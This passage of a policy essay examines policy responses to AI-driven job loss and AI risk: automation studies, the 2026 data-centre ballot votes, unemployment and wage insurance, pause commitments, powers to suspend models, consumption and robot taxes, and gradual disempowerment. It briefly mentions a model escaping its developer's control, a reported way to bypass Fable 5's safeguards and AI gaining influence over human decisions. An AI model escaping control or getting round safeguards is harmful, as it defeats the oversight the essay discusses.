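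Other research has found stronger reactions when people worry about their own jobs. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by economists reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that workers who worried about technology wanted to slow it down but showed little additional interest in compensation. Few people overall supported slowing it down. Battiston and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment that showed people videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for restrictions such as a tax on automation, but not for redistribution.

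These experiments can't fully test Sterri and Skjelbred's argument, because reading a warning alone at a computer is very different from losing a job in the same month as half of one's neighbors. Menon and Zhang varied when job losses would begin, but people might react more to how many happen at once. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that expecting automation would be enough to start a mass movement.

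Many people think that job losses from AI have begun. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, which is probably more than the true share. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found early in 2026 that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

Politicians have done little to organise people around this worry. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% were about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were ways to support AI and invest in it, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. The radical left was the main force for restriction. Radical-right parties, which tend to attract workers at risk from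 automation, mostly supported adoption. This may partly explain why so much worry has produced so little policy. According to *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, politicians tend to think AI will help workers, while citizens more often expect it to replace them and want protection.

### The data centre votes of November 2026

Americans have had more success opposing the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large industrial projects. Other trackers count 44 or 45 measures.

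About half of the measures were in Ohio. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two cities there, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres outright with 76% and 77% of the vote. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Many others are milder. The most common kind caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days.

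Voters' main complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In Ohio, a university poll found similar worries about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). More than half of the measures were started by citizens rather than officials.

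People resisted AI without a wave of layoffs or a national movement. A proposed data centre is easier to organise against than gradual job losses because it has a known address, a scheduled council vote and much the same effect on everyone nearby, all of which gradual job losses lack. Some voters may also have been protesting against AI in general. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead. Perhaps a third of the supporters of a ban mainly wanted AI to be regulated.

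So far, the votes have moved AI elsewhere more than they have limited it. Employers in a town that bans data centres can still rent AI that runs in another state. Before the election, American localities had passed more than 300 bans, but these had delayed only three projects, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies still expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap. State law often protects approved projects, and their owners may gain from the bans because a shortage of new sites lets them charge higher rents.

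Higher rents would slow automation slightly. If they raised the cost of AI computing by 10%, the adoption formula implies a delay of about two weeks when costs fall 13-fold a year, or about two months at Zhu's slower rate. The effect could grow as more projects reach the approval stage. State governments could also do far more than towns. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. Companies could respond by building in other states or abroad, but a statewide ban in Texas would be harder to avoid than a ban in a single Ohio town.

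## Policies for sudden shocks

People who lose their jobs in a mass layoff often earn less for the next 20 years. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured the loss with American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left when the firm cut at least 30% of its workforce. They compared these men with similar men who kept their jobs that year and the next two. They then added up the gap in pay over 20 years, discounting later losses at 5% a year.

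Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their former pay, compared with 2.8 years' worth when unemployment was above 8%. In recessions their earnings fell 39% in the first year and were still 15% to 20% down a decade or more later, compared with 25% and about 10% in better times. Timing mattered most for men in their twenties, who lost 8% of their expected 20-year earnings in good times and 22% in recessions.

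Firms may dismiss people who would have done worse anyway, which would inflate estimates of these losses. In related work, von Wachter and others tested this by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, and found very similar results. The choice of comparison group matters more, since adding people to it who had quit or lost their jobs in smaller cuts lowers the estimated losses by about a quarter.

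### When an occupation shrinks slowly

Losses look much smaller when an occupation declines over decades. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) tracked the earnings, up to 2013, of Swedes who were working in 1985. It used American government handbooks to identify occupations that later shrank by at least a quarter, and compared people who had worked in those occupations in 1985 with similar people in other occupations.

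| Group | Share of expected earnings lost |
|---|---|
| American men in mass layoffs, unemployment below 5% | 9.9% over 20 years |
| American men in mass layoffs, unemployment 8% or more | 19.8% over 20 years |
| Swedes in declining occupations, average | 2% to 5% over 28 years |
| Swedes in declining occupations, lowest-paid third | 8% to 11% over 28 years |

The American figures cover only men who lost their jobs, while the Swedish ones cover everyone in a declining occupation, including people who were never laid off. This explains some of the gap between the two studies. If a quarter of the Swedes had lost 12% of their earnings in layoffs and the rest had lost nothing, the average loss would be 3%. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may also have reduced losses, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in noisier American data.

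There is still good reason to think speed matters. An occupation can shrink slowly through retirements and reduced hiring, and the Swedish losses were worse during recessions. The American comparison between good and bad times also uses the same measure for both, so it is better evidence than the comparison between countries.

### Telephone operators, one city at a time

Dial telephones replaced operators suddenly in each city but took decades to spread across the United States. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find the day each city switched. Their main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, and 261 of them had switched by 1940. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell 50% to 80%. Those jobs had made up about 2% of young women's employment.

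Young women who came of age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to trace them to the next census, since many had changed their names when they married. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators in cities that had not switched. Among those still working, the switch pushed roughly 10% into a lower-paying occupation.

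These results suggest that even a sudden loss of jobs need not harm the next generation. But new jobs seem to have made up for the lost ones less well in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand. Telephone companies planned each switch well ahead, and newspapers reported it, so girls still at school had time to choose other work. An office worker whose employer buys an AI agent may get only a few weeks' warning. Each switch also removed one occupation in one city, whereas a new AI model becomes available to firms everywhere on the same day.

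### What has to exist before the shock

Davis and von Wachter found that earnings start much lower after a layoff in bad times than after one in good times, then recover at about the same pace. Help that arrives two years later can replace some of the lost income, but the worker has already had to look for a job when the market was at its worst. To prevent this, a government has to pay out money and support demand within months.

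A legislature can act within weeks if everyone agrees on the cause. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a huge relief law two weeks after the president declared COVID-19 a national emergency. A shock from automation would be harder to recognise, since even after almost four years of data, economists still disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring of young workers. A policy for shocks should therefore be law before the shock happens. The law has to name the indicator that triggers the policy, the agency that carries it out and the condition that ends it. The same applies to policies for dangerous AI systems, where there may be only hours to act.

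### Unemployment insurance that expands by itself

The United States already has an automatic version of this. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in the state is high. Under one common trigger, the three-month average unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

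The first payment normally arrives about three weeks after someone claims. People need the extra weeks of benefits only after the regular weeks run out, so the trigger can be a few months late without interrupting payments. The extra weeks are also fairly cheap. At $450 a week, 20 weeks cost $9,000 a person, or $18 billion for 2 million people.

The trigger is usually too strict. With national unemployment at 4%, more than 4 million more people would have to be unemployed before the national rate reached 6.5%. The second condition, that unemployment must be rising, can also end the programme too early, because a rate that has stayed high for three years is no longer rising. Congress has had to pass a special extension in every recession since 1990. Graduates who never found a first job usually can't claim at all.

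Benefits also replace little of the long-term loss. Half pay for 46 weeks equals about 0.44 of a year's earnings, or 16% of the 2.8 years of earnings that American men lost in the worst labour markets. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's more generous system covers only a modest share.

In 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployed person's benefit. It chose a flat sum largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Most recipients therefore got more than they had earned at work. Many people still waited over a month for a first payment, and government auditors later estimated fraud in the pandemic programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion. A government has to build the software before a crisis if it wants to pay a percentage of wages quickly and check who is claiming.

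### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who find a new job at lower pay. Until 2022, an American scheme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The scheme covered half the difference in pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year for two years. If that person's long-term loss was 1.4 years' pay, or $70,000, the scheme replaced a seventh of it.

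Wage insurance starts paying only once a displaced worker has taken a new job at lower pay. Paying the maximum to a million people would cost $10 billion. The American scheme added a further delay because officials first had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs. A version for automation should cover every displaced worker, since it is even harder to prove that automation caused a layoff.

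Economists who compared workers just above and just below the age limit found that those eligible for wage insurance were more likely to be back at work in the first years. Wage insurance therefore suits the collapse of one occupation while others are hiring. It does nothing for people who can't find any job, so it would fail in the case that worries Korinek, where machines learn the new jobs too.

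### Emergency transfers

A government can also send money to everyone. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed doing this automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 5% and stays there. The average is 4.33% after one month and 4.67% after two, so the payments would start once the second month's figures came out.

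The rule would miss a slow change. If unemployment rose from 4% by 0.4 points a year, it would reach 8% after ten years without triggering a payment. The rule can also give false alarms. The July 2024 figures crossed the threshold, but no recession followed. If they had triggered a $1,000 payment to each of about 260 million adults, the mistake would have cost $260 billion.

Payments can go out quickly once they are approved. During the pandemic, the US tax authority made the first deposits of up to $1,200 about two weeks after the relief law passed, because it already had many people's bank details. People who filed no tax return, often the poorest, waited longer. The first round cost roughly $270 billion. Together with larger unemployment benefits, the payments cut poverty in 2020 even though unemployment had passed 14%. The poverty rate fell from nearly 12% to about 9% on the official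 measure that counts government aid.

This is strong evidence that cash can protect people through a sudden loss of work, but weaker evidence about automation, because most of the jobs lost in 2020 came back. After a wave of automation, many people would still need a different occupation when the payments ended.

### Promises to pause

Governments and companies need a way to halt a dangerous AI system. The simplest is for developers to say in advance what would make them stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels.

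A pause of this kind has to start before the danger level, because testing takes time. If capability doubles every *T* months and the tests take *d* months, the company should stop at

$$\text{trigger} = \text{danger level} \times 2^{-d/T}.$$

With two months of testing and a doubling time of four months, the trigger is about 71% of the danger level. If faster AI research made capability double every month, the trigger would have to drop to 25%. A trigger that was low enough when the company set it can therefore become dangerously high if it isn't updated as progress speeds up.

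A company can stop immediately, but it bears the cost and may lose customers to rivals that carry on. It also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the promise. Companies sometimes slow down without a trigger, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model in late 2026, but other people can't plan around a decision that depends on one firm's judgement at the time.

### Legal power to withdraw a model

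Governments can remove this dependence on goodwill if they have the legal power to stop a model. The European Commission has had such a power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may hold talks with the company first, and can make any resulting safety commitments legally binding. A company that refuses can be fined.

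In June, the US government used a different power, export control law, to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and a stronger model, Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the third approach, a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

| | European Commission | US export order, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
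| Grounds | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | National security | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Kinds of danger | Any breach of the rules for these models, or a large-scale risk | Not specified in detail | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Record so far | No model withdrawn | Two models offline the same day | Not law |

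The European test is broad, but the process is slow. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 29 August, and that the Commission can run its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports them. In September a Commission spokesman described recall as a measure for "extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *Article 93* does not require months of preparation, but a small team will find it hard to justify a recall without them.

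The American order was much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the two models, and the company complied by turning them off for all customers. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

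Export law was an awkward basis for the suspension. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and that the models might have fallen under an exception for widely distributed software. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the opposite case, that the government acted quickly under broad existing powers to stop a sensitive capability from spreading and doing harm. If the flaw had been serious, a regulator that held talks first would have acted too late.

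Anthropic's bill would make a repeat very difficult. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a judge in Washington before it could suspend the model. No other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the FRONTIER Act gives the government itself the authority to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high bar for suspensions because the law would regulate the company.

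The word "imminent" is the bill's main weakness. A model that helps a lab speed up its research might lead to a loss of control a year later without posing an imminent danger today. A strict test also suits a long ban better than a short one. Suppose that suspending a model costs $50 million a day, and officials fear a $10 billion disaster that is equally likely on each of the next ten days. A five-day suspension would cost $250 million and prevent half the expected harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster over the ten days is above 5%. A judge who required proof that the disaster was more likely than not would refuse the suspension even if the chance were 40%.

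An agency could instead suspend a model for a few days on its own authority, and the suspension would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. This would be almost as fast as the June order, and a court would review the suspension before the costs became large.

### Finding out in time

None of these powers helps if the government doesn't know something has gone wrong. The company usually knows first and has reasons to keep quiet. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach months late, too late for a power to act within hours to be of any use.

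Anthropic's draft bill would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, but would also override state rules on such reports. The European Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Reporting is a much lighter burden than suspending a model, but it fails when companies define incidents narrowly or officials receive more reports than they can read.

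Aviation has partly solved the first problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots have generally escaped penalties for unintentional mistakes that they promptly report to a system run by NASA. This works because pilots want to avoid both crashes and fines. An AI company also has to worry about lawsuits and its share price, so it would need a legal duty to report, with lower penalties for reporting early.

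### Keeping the skill to work by hand

Switching off a system is only an option if people can manage without it. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of regional electricity companies. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

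Hospitals, banks and water companies could preserve the same ability with regular drills. Four days of practice a year, out of about 220 working days, would take under 2% of staff time. The failure itself triggers the response, and the delay can be minutes. Drills raise *R* in the resilience model. They also make threats to withdraw an AI model more believable, since a government will hesitate to turn off a system that its hospitals cannot work without.

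The ability to work without AI erodes gradually. A company that pays for spare staff and old equipment has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so firms will probably drop both unless a regulator requires them. Manual work is also slower, so a hospital that can treat only a third of its usual patients without AI has to decide beforehand which patients to treat first.

### Whether emergency powers would end

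The main objection to giving governments these powers is that governments tend to keep them after the emergency ends. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home 14 months later, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year for more than four decades. A government that could turn off any AI model might use the power against companies that had annoyed it or keep the best models for itself, and people would then have lost control of machines to their own government.

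The events of 2026 partly support this worry. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes had ended it. By then the emergency measure against Anthropic had grown into an informal approval system that also covered OpenAI. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of new models to a few trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

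Supporters of a government power to block AI models usually reply that the law can limit it. Dario Amodei, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". European law gives companies procedural rights before the Commission acts. Courts can also intervene, as they did after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. One court refused to suspend the label and another judge paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Judges are therefore willing to overrule the government on AI, but a company can't predict how they will rule.

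An expiry date limits an emergency power only if someone other than the person using the power has to approve the extension. The US national emergency over Iran expires every year unless the president renews it, which takes only a signature, while Congress needs enough votes to override a veto to end it. For AI, a judge could be required to approve any extension of one model's suspension, and the legislature any extension of the power to suspend models.

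Income support should continue until the indicator that triggered it has recovered, then stop without a vote. In the United States, the extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits ended in July 2020 because of a deadline set four months earlier. Unemployment was still above 10%, and Congress had not agreed on a replacement.

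## Policies for gradual change

When an occupation shrinks over decades, its workers lose much less than people laid off in a recession. A government might therefore slow automation to give workers time to adjust, a policy called gradualism. This also delays cheaper goods and higher wages for everyone else, so economists have tried to work out how much slowing is worthwhile. Two leading studies favour a modest tax on machines for a decade or two, but both assume that displaced workers eventually find other work.

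### A tax that fades away

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) divides the economy into "islands", each standing for one kind of job. At first every island pays the same wage. Then a machine arrives that can do the work on some of them, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers on those islands compete with it, so their wage falls to whatever the machine costs, including tax. If the machine does an hour's work for $20 and the government adds a 10% tax, the workers earn $22 an hour. Wages on the other islands rise. The affected workers want to move there, but only a small share can each year, because finding a new job or learning a new skill takes time. Once they have all moved, everyone earns more than before the machine arrived.

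A slower change costs these workers less because more of them have left by the time wages reach their lowest point. If 5% leave each year, about 90% remain when wages take two years to reach that point, but only about 36% remain when they take 20.

A tax on the machine slows the fall in wages. The best tax at time *t* is

$$\tau_t = \sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar{\chi}_t} - 1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right).$$

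*k* is the amount of work the machines do, and *m* is what firms spend on them. Each island *x* has ℓ workers earning a wage *w*, so ℓ*w* is their total pay. χ is the value to society of giving one more dollar to someone on that island, and χ̄ is the average of χ over everyone. People who have lost income need the dollar more, so their χ is above average. The last bracket is the percentage by which the island's wage falls when machines do 1% more work.

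Suppose the affected workers' total pay is twice what firms spend on the machines, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more machine work lowers their wage by 0.2%. Their part of the sum is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or a tax of 8%, and the other islands add a little more. Some years later, half of these workers have left and firms spend twice as much on machines. If nothing else has changed, the same calculation gives 2%, and the tax falls to zero once all of them have left.

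Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States. Americans who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. The model matches this only if workers move very slowly, with 2.7% of affected workers a year switching to other jobs and another 2% being replaced by a new generation that starts elsewhere. At that pace, about 63% are still in the affected jobs after ten years.

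According to the paper's introduction, the best tax on the machines is 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995. In the detailed results, the starting rate ranges from 7% to 16%, depending on whether households can borrow and share risks. In the most cautious version, the tax starts at 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. Without a tax, the affected workers end up 1% to 3% worse off over their lives and other workers 8% better off. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and worsens the others' by 1 to 2 points.

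Lehr and Restrepo estimate that overall welfare would have been 0.42% lower if the technology had advanced at half the speed, even with no tax in place. A small tax mostly discourages purchases that would barely have saved money, and the government can return the revenue to the public. When slower invention keeps machines expensive for longer, firms pay more for every machine they buy, and nobody receives the difference.

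Paying displaced workers directly would be better than taxing machines and would make the tax unnecessary, but governments have trouble finding these workers. The American programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of pay that workers lost to import competition. A tax on machines reaches the right people automatically, because it raises wages only in jobs the machines can do. It also gives workers a reason to stay in those jobs. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax has to fall faster, and in some versions of their model it becomes a subsidy for machines by 2020.

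### Workers who can't borrow

This argument for a tax relies on giving more weight to people who have lost income. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue for a similar policy without giving any weight to equality.

In their model, displaced workers expect to earn more once they have found a new occupation, but banks won't lend them enough against that future income. Suppose automating a little sooner lowers a displaced worker's income by $100 this year and raises it by $130 in ten years. To an investor who discounts the future at 2% a year, the later $130 is worth about $107 today, so the exchange looks worthwhile. A worker who has run out of savings might discount at 10%, which makes the $130 worth only about $50. Firms use the investor's rate rather than the worker's to decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast.

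In a model calibrated to the American economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention. The best policy extends this to 22 years, with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. To help displaced workers as much by topping up their wages, the government would have to give them about $20,000 each, or $200 billion for 10 million workers.

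The two studies agree closely on the size of the tax, but they are not fully independent evidence, because both fit their models to the same estimates of what happened to routine workers' wages. Beraja and Zorzi also find an overall gain of only 0.20%, which a badly run tax could easily cancel.

### Why such a tax would barely slow AI

Lehr and Restrepo assume that routine automation cut the cost of the affected work by 30% over about two decades. AI's costs are falling so much faster that a 10% tax on AI or a 10% rise in data centre rents would delay adoption by only weeks or a couple of months. To delay it by a year, the tax would have to be about 67% if costs fall at Zhu's rate and 1,200% if they fall at Roodman's. Few governments could collect a tax that high on something firms can buy over the internet from another country.

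Advance notice may be more practical. When workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model can save, the best policy keeps the machines out almost entirely for about five years, which has the same effect as announcing them five years early. No government can keep out AI as a whole for that long without building up an overhang. But a tax office that plans to automate its call centre can tell its staff years ahead, and a regulator can set a date from which it will accept AI-signed accounts.

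Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, looks at how many people retraining programmes can absorb. In this model, machines eventually take a fixed share of jobs, and only the speed varies. If the share is 20% and automation takes 11 years to go from a tenth of that share to nine-tenths, job losses peak at 2% of the workforce a year. If it takes half as long, they peak at 4%. Retraining programmes built for the lower figure would have long queues, and some people would give up and leave the labour force for good. Firms automate too fast because they don't pay for the longer queues they cause.

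The best speed of automation is also higher in a country whose programmes can retrain more people. Levy Yeyati therefore treats investment in retraining and control over speed as complements. The weak point is the assumption that more retraining gets more people into work. Beraja and Zorzi note that such programmes often have mixed results. A two-year course may also teach skills that AI has acquired by the time the course ends.

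Junior jobs also train people. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) finds that automating junior tasks can lower an economy's long-run output if it saves firms only a little money. Young people then earn less at the start of a career and wait longer for it to pay off, so fewer choose careers that depend on experience, and the economy runs short of experienced workers. Yet the change is Pareto efficient in this model, meaning a government can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A subsidy for junior jobs could raise output decades from now, but somebody would have to pay for it today.

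### If there are no other jobs

In all these models of gradualism, displaced workers can move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo's tax falls to zero because workers leave the affected islands. If machines could do the work on every island, workers would have nowhere to move, and ending the tax would expose them to the full fall in wages. A six-year delay would still help, since it would let a 60-year-old work until retirement, but a 30-year-old would lose the same job at 36.

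Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. In a model by Szkróbka and colleagues (2026), a government should begin taxing AI when it can replace cognitive workers in most of what they do, leading them to consider manual jobs. Many programmers retraining as electricians would be a sign of this.

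If the demand for human labour falls permanently, people will need an income that doesn't come from work. They could get it from owning some of the machines or from government payments funded by taxes.

### What to tax when pay shrinks

Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing pay. If these taxes take 25% of all pay and pay makes up 60% of national income, they raise 15% of national income. If pay shrinks to 20% of national income, the same rate raises only 5%.

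The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that governments should not change in advance what they tax, because labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before revenue did. The arithmetic supports this as long as the economy keeps growing. If the economy grows 4% a year, it will be 48% larger after ten years, so pay could drop from 60% of national income to about 41% before taxes on pay raised fewer dollars than they do now. But by then that revenue would have fallen by a third relative to the economy, probably while more people needed support. ITIF's argument is a good reason not to rush, but it doesn't settle what governments should do if labour's share keeps falling.

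*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes moving from taxes on pay to taxes on consumption. People spend from their earnings or their wealth, so a tax on spending reaches the owners of AI companies as well as workers. If its rate stays constant, it also doesn't penalise saving. If consumers spend $20 trillion a year and a 10% tax doesn't change this, the tax raises $2 trillion, enough to pay each of 260 million adults about $7,700. With that payment, someone who spends $30,000 pays $3,000 in tax and comes out $4,700 ahead, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $12,300 more than they get back.

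That is far less than a wage. Paying every adult $40,000 would cost $10.4 trillion, which would take a 52% tax on the same spending. If AI tripled consumption, a tax of about 17% would be enough, so whether a generous basic income is affordable depends mostly on how much richer AI makes the economy. The tax also has a gap, because an owner who reinvests nearly everything pays almost nothing for years while controlling a growing share of the economy.

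Governments can close part of this gap by taxing rents, which are profits beyond what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have built a data centre for a return of $100 million a year and it earns $300 million, a tax of half the extra $200 million would not have stopped them. In practice, rents are hard to tell from a reward for risk. If most similar projects failed, investors may have needed the chance of earning $300 million to invest.

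Korinek and Lockwood also sort several narrower proposals by when they would be useful. They would start the first three in the table before labour income shrinks.

| Proposal | How it works | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government invests in AI and shares the returns | The government profits from companies it has to regulate |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone owns part of the AI companies | People who are short of cash may sell early |
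| Windfall clause | Companies promise to share exceptional profits | It is voluntary |
| Token tax | Consumers pay a tax on the text and other output they buy from AI | People can run free models at home |
| Compute or robot tax | Firms pay a tax on chips or machines | It discourages investment that still benefits people |

The big advantage of ownership over transfers is that it works as insurance, because AI shares should be worth most in the future where people's work is worth least. But a fund has to be enormous to replace wages. At a return of 4% a year, it would need $32.5 trillion, more than ten times what Norway's oil fund holds, to pay each of 260 million adults even $5,000 a year. Timing also matters, since a fund that bought the Nasdaq 100 at its October 2026 record would have lost a fifth of its money at one point in November.

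The objection to robot taxes is mostly compatible with the case for gradualism because the two concern different periods. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) also finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main scenario, and that a higher consumption tax should fund transfers to unskilled workers when machines can easily replace them. But it compares economies that have finished adjusting, and Korinek and Lockwood consider only tax rates that never change. Lehr and Restrepo's tax is for the transition, and they also find that the best rate in the long run is zero.

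Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it themselves. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy, so they propose taxing the systems' capital directly. As with a forest, people can take more now or let the capital grow and take more later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. If the systems owned $100 trillion, a 4% tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year, or nearly $500 for everyone alive. This assumes that governments could still make the systems pay, which might not be possible once the systems ran most of the economy.

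### Keeping people's influence

Redistribution can protect living standards without protecting human control, since it leaves people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues propose preventing gradual disempowerment by measuring how much influence people have, strengthening it, and limiting the influence of AI.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely seen content people still create. For politics, one of its indicators is the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

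Most of these indicators are harder to measure than they sound. Suppose a loan officer approves 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The bank could still report 300 human decisions. It would be more accurate to add known mistakes to the recommendations, count how many the officer catches, and check whether the bank changes a decision when the officer objects. Labour's share of income is much easier to find, but it might give little warning because it can stay high until machines learn the last essential tasks.

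To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They acknowledge that such rules give up some of the value AI could produce, and that the more value the rules give up, the more firms gain by getting around them. A company with a 3% profit margin can't afford human approval that adds 5% to its costs unless its competitors are bound by the same rule, including any foreign suppliers its customers could switch to. Countries that refuse the limits might also end up the richest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

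Kulveit and colleagues' ideas for strengthening people include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell a tenant how it would affect the rent. But the tenant would have to trust whoever built the delegate, which might be a company lobbying for the bill. These ideas also don't replace the leverage people have because employers and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing picture of how people would still steer a society in which AI does most of the work. Measurement is the one proposal of theirs that governments could start now, and it would at least show whether the others were becoming urgent.

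### Stress tests for institutions that rely on AI

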